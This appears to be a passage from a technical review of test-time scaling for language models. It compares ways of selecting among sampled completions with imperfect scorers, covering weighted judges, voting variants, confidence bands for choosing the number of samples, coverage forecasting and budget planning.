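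Weaver chose among repeated samples from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and reached an average accuracy of 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. The reported improvement was 13.5% over majority voting and 17.1% over averaging the scores without weights. Running dozens of large scorers takes a lot of computing, so the researchers also trained a small 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score. It kept 98.7% of the accuracy and cut the computing needed for verification by up to 99.97%.

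The independence assumption is the weak point because judges' errors are strongly correlated. Suppose the first two scorers in the example also share a bias toward long answers, which adds 0.02 to their covariance. The formula now gives 0.79 for the first scorer instead of 0.7, and 0.18 for the third instead of 0.2. It counts the shared bias as accuracy, so it gives the two biased scorers more weight and the unbiased one less.

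Iyengar found that Weaver beat LLM judges at selecting answers on MATH-500 but lost to a single judge call per completion on GPQA. It isn't clear that shared bias caused the GPQA result, but a combined scorer such as Weaver needs testing on the task at hand.

### Separating quality from shared bias

Combining judges' scores can sometimes remove correlated errors. Suppose judge A's score is quality plus a bonus for length, and judge B's is quality plus twice that bonus. Their errors are perfectly correlated, and averaging the scores leaves 1.5 times the bonus in the result. But doubling A's score and subtracting B's cancels the bonus and leaves only quality. This works because the two bonuses differ in size. If both judges gave the same bonus, no combination of their scores would separate it from quality.

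Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, look for such combinations without labels. They assume that a few hidden factors, one of them quality and the others biases, influence many judges at once. CARE uses the correlations between scores to separate the effects of these factors from direct links between particular judges. By default, it treats the factor with the strongest shared influence as quality, so if length affected most judges' scores more than quality did, it would pick length instead. A few labelled examples can guard against that. A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles right-or-wrong and preference judgments. It divides the judges into three groups that should be independent once the hidden factors are known, and uses correlations across all three groups together.

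The tests used 11 to 20 LLM judges with at most 14 billion parameters. CARE had the lowest average error on all six datasets with numerical ratings. Its headline result, 26.8% less error, is relative to majority voting on one dataset, UltraFeedback. Averaging is a more natural baseline for ratings, and CARE's error was 9% lower than averaging's on UltraFeedback and 17% lower across all six datasets. On five of six classification and preference datasets, CARE-Tensor scored higher than every older method. On the sixth, it scored 73.1%, compared with 73.5% for a 2013 method for combining human annotators' labels. The first version of CARE is less dependable on such tasks, and on one preference dataset it scored 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for a plain majority vote.

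The length example is a counterexample to Kohli's claim that no weighting can make a panel worth 2.2 independent votes worth three, because the formula for a panel's worth assumes equal weights. Kohli's experiments are a better reason to doubt that weighting helps much. Two established ways of weighting judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. A third, which used the measured correlations directly, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. Kohli didn't test CARE. Correlation-based weights can also increase random error. In the length example, if each score also has random error with variance 1, doubling A and subtracting B gives a variance of 5, compared with 0.5 for the average.

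### Votes weighted by score

The remaining methods keep one scorer and change the selection rule. In the earlier example with six completions, majority voting selects the answer 12 (three votes, low scores), best-of-6 selects 20 (one vote, top score) and score-weighted voting selects 15 (two votes, middling scores).

In weighted voting with many samples, an answer's total score is proportional to how often the generator gives that answer multiplied by the answer's average score. One outlier score therefore has little effect, and answers that the generator reaches repeatedly get higher totals. This may explain why weighted voting clearly beat best-of-32 in the AIME results reported earlier.

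Weighted voting can fail even with a perfect scorer. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and a partly correct one is worth 0.5, and the scorer reports both exactly. If the generator gives the partly correct answer more than twice as often as the best one, the partly correct answer wins the vote however many samples the system draws. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Best-of-Majority*. Best-of-N with the same scorer would submit the best answer if it appeared even once.

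Weighted voting also depends on where zero falls on the score scale. Adding 10 to every score doesn't affect best-of-N, but it makes weighted voting nearly equivalent to majority voting. If scores are negative, each extra vote lowers an answer's total. This may explain why, in *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025), weighted voting with the reward model GRM scored only 54.9% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, while best-of-N and majority voting both scored above 76%.

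All voting methods must recognize when two differently worded answers are the same, or they will split the correct answer's votes. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that majority and weighted voting both lose a lot of accuracy as this matching gets worse. They instead trained a small verifier that reads the generator's internal representations of all N answers together, so it can learn how to use agreement between them. It improved best-of-64 accuracy on hard mathematics problems by up to 6% relative to strong baselines, and took 0.006 seconds to judge 16 answers. However, it needs labelled training data and access to the generator's internals.

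### Voting among the winners

Rakhsha and colleagues start from the observation that best-of-N is itself a random procedure. If you ran it again on the same question with new samples, it might submit a different answer. In one experiment with N = 64, it had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being right on about 175 of 500 mathematics questions. On many such questions, the correct answer is the one that best-of-N would submit most often. Their method, Majority of the Bests, tries to find that answer without drawing more completions:

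1. Draw N completions and score them.
2. Pick m of them at random, allowing repeats, and note the answer of the highest-scoring one.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 10,000, and submit the answer that won most often.

Step 2 uses only completions that the system already has, so the repeats cost almost nothing. For the six completions above, the shares of wins can be calculated exactly:

| Answer | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
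|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (three votes, low scores) | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| 15 (two votes, middling scores) | 50% × 2/3 = 33% | 44% | 45% | 42% |
| 20 (one vote, top score) | 17% | 31% | 42% | 52% |

At m = 1 the method is majority voting, in between it submits 15, and by m = 4 it gives the same answer as best-of-6. Only the order of the scores matters, so an extreme score counts no more than any other top score, and shifting the zero point of the scale changes nothing.

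The choice of m is a compromise. If m equals N, the top-scored completion appears in about 63% of the random sets and wins whenever it appears, so the method always gives the same answer as best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the scores, the estimated shares approach the true best-of-m probabilities if m grows with N but more slowly. Setting m to the square root of N works well, as does their automatic rule for choosing m.

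This guarantee is useful only if the correct answer is the most likely winner. Suppose best-of-m is right 40% of the time on a question. If the other 60% is split among several wrong answers, none above 35%, the method is almost always right with enough samples. If the other 60% all goes to one wrong answer, the method is almost always wrong with enough samples and does worse than best-of-m.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested three generators and two reward models on five benchmarks, which makes 30 combinations. With the automatic choice of m, the method beat best-of-N in 25. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B with the GRM reward model and 128 completions:

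| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority voting | Weighted voting | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 66.1% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 49.0% | 52.5% | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 80.4% | 81.3% | 82.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.7% | 76.2% | 54.9% | 77.4% |

On MATH-500, averaged over all six pairs of generator and reward model, the method beat best-of-N by 6.6 points but weighted voting by only 1.4, so most of the improvement over best-of-N came from using votes at all. The method's advantage over weighted voting is that its accuracy doesn't collapse when the score scale is unsuitable.

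It does worse than best-of-N when the scorer is good and correct answers are rare. Suppose one of 128 completions is correct and the reward model rightly scores it highest. Best-of-128 submits it. With m = 11, roughly the square root of 128, that completion appears in only 8% of the random sets, so a wrong answer is submitted if one wins more often. Rakhsha and colleagues found that reducing the number of completions from N to m did the most harm on questions where the reward model was accurate and the generator weak.

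### Excluding rare answers

Best-of-Majority, a method from Di and colleagues, combines votes and scores more crudely. It discards every answer that appears too rarely and submits the highest-scored of the rest. If it drops answers with only one vote, it too submits 15 in the example with six completions.

The reason for distrusting rare answers is that a reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about them. Let ε be the scorer's typical error, measured as the root-mean-square error over the generator's completions. An answer that the generator gives with probability π contributes π × error² to the average squared error, so its own error can be at most

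ε / √π.

With ε = 0.05, the error is at most 0.25 on an answer that appears in 4% of completions, but it can reach 1 on an answer that appears, on average, once in 400 completions. An error of 1 is enough to give a worthless answer a perfect score. Best-of-400 has a 63% chance of drawing the rarer answer at least once.

Let π* be the probability that the generator gives the best answer, and ε* the scorer's error on that answer. If N is somewhat larger than 1/π*, Best-of-Majority's expected loss from submitting one answer is at most ε* + ε/√π*, up to a constant factor. The worst-case loss of best-of-N grows like ε√N until it reaches its maximum, so more samples can increase it. Di and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the Best-of-Majority bound by more than a constant factor under the same assumptions, one of which is that the question has a single best answer. In their experiments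 on mathematics problems, Best-of-Majority outperformed both majority voting and best-of-N.

The worst case occurs only when the scorer's errors happen to be unfavorable, and a developer whose reward model scores rare answers well gets worse results by excluding them. The cutoff is also hard to set because π* is unknown and varies between questions. The loss from excluding rare answers can be large. In the earlier MATH results, Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved about a third of the problems but could solve nearly all of them with enough completions. A rule that excludes rare answers would miss many of those problems, though solving them would require a scorer that can pick out one good completion among thousands.

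### Softer and more pessimistic selection

Essays and most programs have no final answer to count, so voting is hard to apply. Soft best-of-N works for any kind of completion. It draws the winner at random from the N completions, with probabilities proportional to

exp(β × score).

At β = 0 every completion is equally likely to be chosen, and as β grows the rule approaches best-of-N. With β = 5 and the six completions above, the submission would be 20 about 69% of the time, 15 about 25% of the time, and 12 otherwise.

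Aminian and colleagues assume that scores lie between 0 and a maximum R, and prove that the KL divergence from the generator then never exceeds βR, whatever the number of completions. For best-of-N, the divergence can keep growing with the logarithm of N. In their bound on the loss in quality, one term contains a measure of the scorer's error that rises with β, from the average squared error towards the largest squared error on any completion. Another term, proportional to 1/β, accounts for the loss from sometimes not choosing the top-scored completion. If the scorer is perfect, the first term vanishes and the second remains, so the bound is lowest for plain best-of-N.

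The experiment used a small generator, OLMo-2 1B, and an LLM judge to measure "true" quality. With a weak reward model, quality under best-of-N declined at large N, and softening reduced the decline. The right β depends on the scorer's errors, so a developer still needs labels or some other independent measure of quality to set it.

Even soft selection can give one extreme score enormous influence. At β = 1, a completion that scores 10 is about 8,100 times as likely to win as one that scores 1. Pessimistic selection increases the weight more slowly. Aminian and colleagues describe a version from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), which penalizes departures from the generator using the chi-squared divergence instead of KL. This is, up to a constant, the quantity that Mukherjee and colleagues limit in the work described earlier. If the penalty has strength b, maximizing the average score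 minus the penalty multiplies each completion's original probability by

max(0, score − λ) / b,

where λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Completions below the cutoff never win, and above it the weight rises in a straight line. With a cutoff of 0, a score of 10 is only ten times as likely to win as a score of 1. The 2025 paper proves that the quality of its method doesn't degrade as N grows, unlike that of best-of-N.

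*From Curiosity to Caution* changes the scores instead. It trains a separate model on typical completions and lowers a completion's score if that model makes large errors on it, since the reward model is probably less reliable there too. This helps if unusual completions with high scores are mostly overrated, but does harm if the correct solution is unusual.

How much this restraint helps depends on the reward model. In the tests by Gui and colleagues described earlier, the top-scored completions were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task.

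## How well can a small trial predict the best number of samples?

Suppose a developer wants to choose N for best-of-N sampling. They draw 64 completions for each of 100 labelled questions and, after each draw, note whether the top-scored completion so far is correct. Averaging over the questions gives an estimate of accuracy at every N from 1 to 64, from only 6,400 completions. A larger trial can make these estimates as precise as the developer likes. Accuracy at N = 1,000 is harder to estimate, because it depends on completions so rare that the trial may contain none.

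### One error band for every N

An ordinary 95% error bar is valid for a single value of N that the developer chose before seeing any results. If the developer instead picks the highest point on the curve, the winner's curse makes that point's error bar miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, measured this with GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B. They repeatedly chose the best strategy on 150 GSM8K questions, calculated an ordinary 95% upper limit on its error rate, and checked the limit on the remaining questions. The limit was too low in about 8% of trials when they chose only the number of votes in a majority vote, and in about 22% when they also chose among prompts, temperatures and other rules. For a strategy fixed in advance, the limit was too low 4% to 7% of the time on average.

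A simultaneous error band avoids this problem. It has a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy at every N at once, so it stays valid however the developer picks N. The simplest way to build one is to widen the error bar at each N until the bars' chances of missing the true accuracy add up to at most 5%. This takes more runs, where a run is one series of completions for one question. By a standard calculation, measuring accuracy to within ±1/32, or about 3 percentage points, takes about 1,000 runs for one N fixed in advance and about 3,000 for all 64 values of N.

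In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) calculate that 30 runs of 64 completions on each of 100 MMLU-Pro questions require 192,000 completions, 30 times as many as the developer needed to draw the curve.

### Why revisiting every question helps

Much of that cost comes from treating the questions as a random sample. Write q for best-of-N's accuracy on one question and A for its average over all of them. If someone picks a question at random and runs best-of-N once, the variance of the result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) is

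A(1 − A) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q across questions.

The first term is within-question variance, which comes from chance in which completions are drawn for a given question. The second is between-question variance, which comes from some questions being easier than others.

Suppose best-of-64 is right 93% of the time on half of the questions and 7% of the time on the other half. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.065 is within questions and 0.185, or 74%, is between them. Running 100 randomly drawn questions once each gives a standard error of 5 points. Running every question in a list of 100 once reduces it to 2.6 points, because the choice of questions no longer adds variance. Sarkar and Baichoo found a similar split in 185 sets of real completions and scores, with about three quarters of the variance at N = 64 typically between questions.

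Visiting the questions equally often lowers the variance, but the standard exact-binomial calculation doesn't account for this, and in their tests equal visits saved nothing without a new calculation. Their method, the paired audit, makes two fresh runs on every question and counts the questions where exactly one run ends in a correct answer. The chance of such a disagreement is 2q(1 − q), exactly twice the within-question variance, so few disagreements justify a narrower band. The audit repeats this in further pairs of rounds and shortens the runs once the band is narrow enough at the largest values of N.

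Sarkar and Baichoo tried this on 100 MMLU-Pro questions, with GPT-6 Luna as the generator and the model's own average token log-probability as the score. The audit needed 79,133 completions on average, 41% of the 192,000, and the generation cost fell from $4.61 to $1.91. A formula fitted to older data had predicted 78,656 completions. But that forecast used a within-question variance measured on 409,448 separate completions, so a developer with only a rough guess at the variance would probably get a less accurate forecast.

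For a wider band of ±1/16, the audit typically needed 40% more completions than the best alternative on the 185 sets, because its first two complete rounds already used more than the alternative's whole trial. At ±1/64, it typically needed about half as many as the best alternative.

### What a band does for the choice of N

A developer with a valid band can rule out any N whose upper limit is below the lower limit at some other N. They can also subtract the known cost of sampling from the middle of the band and choose the N with the highest result. Because the midpoint is off by at most 1/32 at every N, the earlier regret bound implies that this choice is at most 1/16, or 6.25 points, worse than the best N in the range.

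That guarantee can be too weak to help. In the MMLU-Pro study, going from 1 completion to 64 raised best-of-N accuracy only from 73.6% to 76.7%, so almost any N would have been within 6.25 points of the best, ignoring compute. The bands were more useful for comparing best-of-N accuracy with coverage, which rose to 96.0% and, even allowing for the bands, was at least 12 points above best-of-64 accuracy. The generator often produced correct answers that the scorer didn't select, so improving the scorer could raise accuracy more than changing N could.

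Small differences are common. On the 185 stored sets, accuracy typically came within 1/32 of its best value by N = 10. Comparing two strategies directly on the same questions takes far fewer questions than waiting for their separate error limits to stop overlapping. Li and Long needed 397 MATH-500 questions to establish that nine votes beat a single sample for Qwen2.5-7B. With separate limits, they would have needed about 9,400.

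### Labels and new questions

All of this assumes the labels are correct. If the running example's verifier did the grading, more data would only narrow the band for a single sample around 41% instead of the true 30%.

The audit needs few labels per run, because a new label is needed only when a completion scores higher than all the earlier ones. If there are no ties, this happens at the kth draw with probability 1/k, so a run of 64 needs about five labels on average. The MMLU-Pro audit used 6,160 labels. Software can easily check that many multiple-choice answers, but labeling that many completions would be a lot of work for human experts.

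The band also describes accuracy only on the questions in the trial. For new questions of the same kind, the between-question variance returns. Sarkar and Baichoo extend the band to new questions by adding

√( ln(2K/α) / (2m) )

to each side, where m is the number of questions in the trial, K is the largest N and α is the extra chance of failure that the developer accepts. With 100 questions, K = 64 and α = 5%, this adds 20 points on each side. Reducing the addition to 3 points takes about 4,000 questions. The formula is cautious, and the choice of N suffers less than the estimate of accuracy, because errors shared by every N cancel.

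Li and Long's own upper limits on the error rate apply to new questions and remain valid after any search through a list of strategies written down beforehand, but they are loose. On 659 GSM8K questions, the strategy they chose for GPT-4.1 mini had an error rate of 3.9%, and the upper limit was 10.9%. Lowering the limit to twice the error rate would take about 1,850 questions. The number of strategies matters much less, because the penalty for adding more grows only logarithmically. In their calculations, going from 4 strategies to 24 increased the required number of questions by 7% to 11%.

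### Why accuracy at small N doesn't determine accuracy at large N

Dorner and colleagues prove that even knowing the exact accuracy of best-of-N at every N up to 16 isn't enough to predict its accuracy at large N. For any such starting curve that doesn't itself lead to perfect accuracy, there are two scorers that match it as closely as you like, but accuracy then falls towards 0% with one and climbs towards 100% with the other. They prove a similar result for rejection sampling.

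To see how, take the running example's generator and verifier, and let the verifier give an exceptionally high score to one completion in 1,000. With scorer A these completions are always correct, and with scorer B they are always wrong. Everything else about the error rates stays the same. Best-of-N then gives:

| Completions drawn | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
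| Scorer A | 30.0% | 58.6% | 66.3% | 67.9% | 87.4% | 100% |
| Scorer B | 30.0% | 58.4% | 65.0% | 61.9% | 24.3% | 0% |

The two differ by only 1.3 points at N = 16, which a band of ±3 points would easily hide, but at N = 10,000 one is perfect and the other is useless.

This happens because the winner of N completions usually comes from roughly the top 1/N of scores, as Gui and colleagues also stress. A trial with 64 completions of a question contains, on average, only 0.064 completions from the top thousandth. Pooling questions helps if the scorer behaves similarly on all of them, but even 100 questions with 16 completions each would contain only one or two of the exceptional completions in this example.

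Sarkar and Baichoo use this to show that any method that guarantees a ±1/32 band up to N = K with 95% confidence must draw at least about 19 × K completions on average, even if the scorer turns out to be perfectly well behaved. For K = 10,000, that is about 186,000 completions. This many are needed to rule out a rare type of completion that would change the result.

If the developer assumes that the ROC curve is concave, accuracy can't fall as N grows, which rules out scorer B. Accuracy can still climb to 100%, or, under rejection sampling, stop improving right after the last measurement. The developer therefore gets a lower limit on accuracy at larger N but no useful upper limit.

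Real scorers also diverge in this way, though less dramatically. When Dorner and colleagues ran best-of-N on all of GSM8K, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good scorers at small numbers of samples but differed clearly at larger ones.

### Forecasting coverage

Forecasting is still possible with an assumption about how the unmeasured part relates to the measured part. Coverage is the easiest to forecast because it doesn't involve a scorer and depends only on how the single-sample accuracy p varies across questions.

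Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. They estimate both from the number of successes on each question. The predicted share of questions still unsolved after N draws is then

B(α, β + N) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, average accuracy is 30%, and every tenfold increase in N roughly halves the unsolved share. The first row below gives the resulting coverage. In the second row, 10% of the questions are impossible for the generator and the others follow a beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 0.8.

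| Completions drawn | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impossible questions | 30% | 62% | 81% | 90% | 95% |
| 10% impossible | 30% | 62% | 79% | 86% | 88% |

The two curves are within a point of each other up to N = 10, so a developer could hardly tell them apart with a trial of that size. The forecast for N = 10,000 depends on which assumption the developer makes.

Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on mathematics, programming and jailbreaking prompts, using 10,000 stored attempts per problem to calculate the true coverage. From small samples, they predicted coverage at up to 1,000 attempts more accurately than older methods did. One older method fits a power law, in which multiplying N by ten always multiplies the predicted value by the same factor. It often predicted success rates above 100%. It also treats the coverage estimates at different N as independent,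 although they all come from the same samples. Kazdan and colleagues also improved their predictions by giving more of the trial's attempts to the hardest problems, which determine coverage at large N.

Iyengar found the opposite ranking on MATH and CodeContests. With 32 completions per problem, a power law predicted coverage for N up to 8,192 with an average error of 2.6 points, compared with 3.3 for a beta model. The studies fitted their models differently, and Kazdan and colleagues expect power laws to do better when more samples are available.

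Iyengar also treated 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified as if they were repeated attempts by one system. All of them failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues. The beta model's prediction of coverage was off by 3.8 points because it allowed for too few unsolvable issues. A more flexible model that allowed for them was off by 2.2 points. When the pilot contained only a few of the oldest systems, every method's forecasts were far too low because the newer systems were much stronger.

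### Forecasting the selected completion

Iyengar forecast accuracy after selection by combining a model of question difficulty with estimates of the verifier's error rates. The table compares the average error of this forecast, in percentage points, with that of a power law fitted to the accuracy observed in the pilot. Both averages cover all values of N beyond those in the pilot.

| What the forecast covers | Largest N | Iyengar's model | Power law |
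|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and CodeContests, simulated verifier | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 8,192 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
| HumanEval, original tests | about 128 | 1.69 | 2.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, LLM verifier with a threshold | 16 | 2.74 | 6.70 |
| SWE-bench Verified, highest verifier score | 16 | 3.28 | 1.58 |

The model does best where accuracy levels off, because its formula includes the precision ceiling, while the power law keeps predicting growth. The model assumes that the verifier's error rates on the pilot completions also apply to later ones. This is often reasonable for an accept-or-reject verifier, because later completions come from the same distribution and any accepted completion can be selected. The simulated verifier is an especially favorable case, since it makes the kind of errors the model assumes. With real tests, the model's advantage over the power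 law shrinks to about half a point.

Selection by the highest score is harder to predict because the forecast depends on the few best-scored patches. On SWE-bench, the pilots had only two to six attempts per issue. Iyengar's model overpredicted by 5 points when it used the pattern of extreme scores seen in the pilot, and underpredicted by 7 when it used Gaussian tails. The assumption about rare scores therefore moved the forecast by 12 points, even though the largest N was only 16. The power law's success here is also limited evidence, because both methods were off by about the same amount at N = 16.

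*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) makes the Gaussian assumption explicitly. The method takes the highest reward-model scores in a sample, finds the normal distribution whose upper tail matches their mean and variance, and uses it to calculate the expected top score among N draws. The other scores can follow any distribution. This predicts the top score but not the quality of the completion that receives it. For scorers A and B above, the top scores would rise identically while accuracy rose for one and fell for the other.

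*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) predicts the quality of best-of-N results for N up to 30, using a formula based on measurements of a reward model's errors on validation data. Across 15 combinations of task and reward model, the predictions had an average relative error of 2.9%. But one constant in the formula comes from the measured curve of a perfect selector, so the result doesn't show that a few completions per question are enough to predict quality at N = 30.

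Majority voting is easier to extrapolate because its result at large N depends on the most common answer, which even a modest sample usually reveals. Li and Long give a bound for a question with at most m possible answers. If the correct answer's probability is higher than that of every wrong answer by at least Δ, the chance that N votes pick a wrong one is at most

(m − 1) · exp(−NΔ²/2).

With two possible answers and a lead of 0.3, the chance of error after 100 votes is at most about 1%. If a wrong answer has the lead, more votes make the correct answer less likely to win. With nine samples per problem on MATH-500, a wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. If those leads aren't due to chance, more votes won't help on these problems. But a wrong answer got at least six of the nine votes on only 6.2% and 11.8% of problems,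 respectively, so many of the other votes were close enough that more samples could change the leader.

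## How can a system choose its strategy when the scorer is imperfect?

Choosing a good strategy is easier than forecasting its performance accurately, because a forecast can be wrong by several points and still rank the strategies correctly. But the choice requires some measurement, because no strategy is best everywhere. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared well-known strategies on eight open models and four reasoning datasets and found that none was best overall. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best strategy depends heavily on the generator, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem.

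A developer can run a pilot on labelled data and then pick one sampling strategy for a whole type of question. The system can also pick a strategy for each question before it starts sampling, or decide what to do next as completions arrive. Scoring errors enter at a different point in each case.

### Planning from a labelled pilot

Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, decides how to divide a fixed budget between generators, completions and checks. It needs a pilot in which every completion has a correctness label as well as the verifier's verdict or score. Most of the experiments used 32 completions per question. SPLIT then works in four steps:

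1. **Difficulty.** For each generator, it estimates how single-sample accuracy varies across questions, usually by fitting a beta distribution to the pilot's success counts.
2. **Overlap between generators.** Suppose two generators each always solve half of the questions and never solve the rest. One completion from each covers 50% of the questions if they solve the same half, and 100% if they solve opposite halves. SPLIT estimates one correlation for each pair of generators.
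3. **Verifier errors.** It estimates the TPR and FPR, how much they vary between questions and, for LLM judges, how strongly repeated verdicts on the same completion agree.
4. **Choice.** It puts these estimates into the success formula given earlier, averages over questions, and repeats the calculation for every configuration on a list. It picks the configuration with the highest predicted success within the budget.

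Generators can succeed and fail on many of the same problems, which limits the gain from mixing them. On MATH, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80. If the two models failed independently, mixing them would add 5 points. SPLIT predicted a gain of 2.4 points, and the actual gain was 1.6.

Iyengar calibrated SPLIT on half of each benchmark's questions and measured its regret on the other half. Regret is the number of percentage points by which SPLIT fell short of the best configuration in hindsight. The fixed rules included always using the strongest model, never repeating a check and always using the same threshold.

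| Benchmark and verifier | SPLIT | Best fixed rule | Worst fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | 11.95 | 19.81 |
| CodeContests, simulated verifier | 0.82 | 0.78 | 5.31 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | 0.94 | 3.74 |
| MATH-500, LLM judges | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.69 |
| GPQA, LLM judges | 0.02 | 1.20 | 3.84 |
| SWE-bench Verified, LLM verifier | 0.33 | 2.62 | 3.58 |

SPLIT's regret ranged from 0.02 to 0.82 points, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. For example, checking each completion only once was nearly optimal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA, where extra judge calls helped.

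The first row makes the fixed rules look worse than they are. In that test, a Llama-3-8B completion used 1 unit of the budget, a Llama-3-70B completion used about 8, and a verifier call used 0.25. With a budget of 4 units, SPLIT drew three completions from the small model and got 36% of problems right. The rule of always using the strongest model submitted nothing because a single completion exceeded the budget, and few developers would use that rule with so small a budget.

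With CodeContests' public tests, SPLIT beat the strongest-model rule by only 0.32 points, which could easily be chance. The best strategy also depends on prices. When Iyengar charged the same amount per token for every model, always using the strongest one was optimal on CodeContests and beat SPLIT by half a point.

A version of SPLIT that treated generators' failures and repeated judge calls as independent had 1.2 to 4.8 times as much regret. Regret rose from 0.54 to 1.69 points on MATH, and from 0.11 points for the comparable version of SPLIT to 0.53 on GPQA. This was still far less than the fixed rules' largest losses, so even a simplified plan based on a pilot can be useful.

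This depends on labels from a better source than the verifier. If the verifier labelled its own pilot, every completion it accepted would count as correct, so its measured FPR would be zero. SPLIT would then recommend a plan suited to a verifier that makes no errors.

### Choosing a threshold for a coding agent

On SWE-bench Verified, the system had to choose how strictly to filter an agent's patches. An LLM estimated the probability that each patch was correct, and the system could ignore these estimates or require at least 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. It then submitted a random patch from those that passed, or nothing if none did.

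As noted earlier, a threshold of 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved in one attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches. Rejecting wrong patches didn't help, because a wrong patch and no patch both counted as failures. If submitting a wrong patch were worse than submitting none, the filter might be worth using even for a single attempt.

SPLIT therefore used no verifier for one attempt, a threshold for two, and a stricter threshold for four or more. Across the five attempt counts tested, from 1 to 16, a fixed threshold of 0.5 lost an average of 2.62 points, and ignoring the verifier lost an average of 3.58.

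SPLIT got this right only when it let the verifier's error rates vary between issues. The verifier was more lenient on easy issues. A version with one pooled set of error rates chose the strictest threshold for 16 attempts, and its average regret was 2.36 points, almost as high as the fixed threshold's.

Pooling pass rates across issues can mislead. Suppose a strict threshold passes 60% of correct patches overall but only 5% of those for hard issues. If 3 of 16 patches for a hard issue are correct, the pooled rate implies a 94% chance that at least one of them passes, but the actual chance is 14%.

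A developer doesn't know in advance which version of SPLIT to use. Choosing the version automatically, based on the pilot, gave a regret of 0.56 points here, compared with 0.33 for the better version.

The plan was also the best only among the threshold rules. Submitting the highest-scoring patch beat every threshold at two or more attempts, by 4.4 points at 16 attempts, partly because it always submits something. A planner can't recommend a strategy that isn't on its list, so the list should include simple alternatives like this one.

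### Predicting the gain for each question

A single plan treats easy and hard questions alike. In 2024, two groups of researchers proposed adjusting the strategy to each question's difficulty.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) sorted MATH problems into five difficulty levels and used separate problems to choose the best strategy for each level. The paper argues that easier problems tend to benefit when the model revises its answer several times, while harder ones tend to need independent attempts or a search guided by a process reward model. Choosing the strategy by difficulty beat best-of-N with about a quarter of the compute.

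Snell and colleagues measured difficulty in two ways, both using 2,048 completions per problem: the share of correct completions, which requires knowing the answer, and the average score from a learned verifier, which doesn't. If the verifier overrates every completion of a problem equally, best-of-N still picks the same completion, but the average score makes the problem look easier than it is, and the system may choose the wrong strategy. They also didn't count the compute needed to generate the 2,048 completions, which would be far too much for most deployed systems.

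In *Learning How Hard to Think*, Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) avoided that overhead by predicting difficulty from the question alone. In one version, a small neural network takes the generator's internal representation of the question as input and predicts how much each further completion would improve the result. The system then generates each extra completion for the question with the largest predicted improvement.

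If one completion is correct with probability p and the verifier is perfect, the kth completion raises the chance of success by

p(1 − p)^(k−1).

Suppose the system keeps drawing as long as the next completion adds at least half a percentage point:

| Predicted p | 0% | 1% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions drawn | 0 | 69 | 29 | 17 | 7 |

A tiny error near zero can therefore waste many completions. If the generator can't solve a question but the prediction is 1%, the system wastes 69 completions on it. Damani and colleagues had this problem with programming tasks, half of which their generator never solved. At large budgets, their allocation did worse than giving every task the same number of completions. They fixed this by grouping tasks with similar predictions and setting one budget per group. In mathematics, where the generator solved all but 5% of the problems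 at least once, their method matched the success rate of uniform best-of-N with 25% to 50% less compute at moderate and large budgets.

Those tests assumed that the system would recognize any correct completion, so they measured coverage and left out selection errors. Now suppose the running example's verifier labels the training data. It accepts 20% of wrong completions, so an impossible question appears to have a success rate of 20% and gets 17 completions. All 17 are wrong, and the verifier has a 98% chance of accepting at least one.

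Damani and colleagues also tested their method on chat, where a reward model supplied the training targets, picked the responses and measured the results. On the full set of conversations, the method used up to 10% less compute for the same average reward. The experiment had no independent measure of quality, so it isn't clear whether the responses were really as good.

Huang and colleagues extended the idea from choosing the number of completions to choosing the method. Their utility, given earlier, is accuracy minus penalties for token use and waiting time. The system has to predict all three because none is known before sampling. It predicts token use and waiting time from each strategy's average on the training questions, which worked nearly as well as using the true values.

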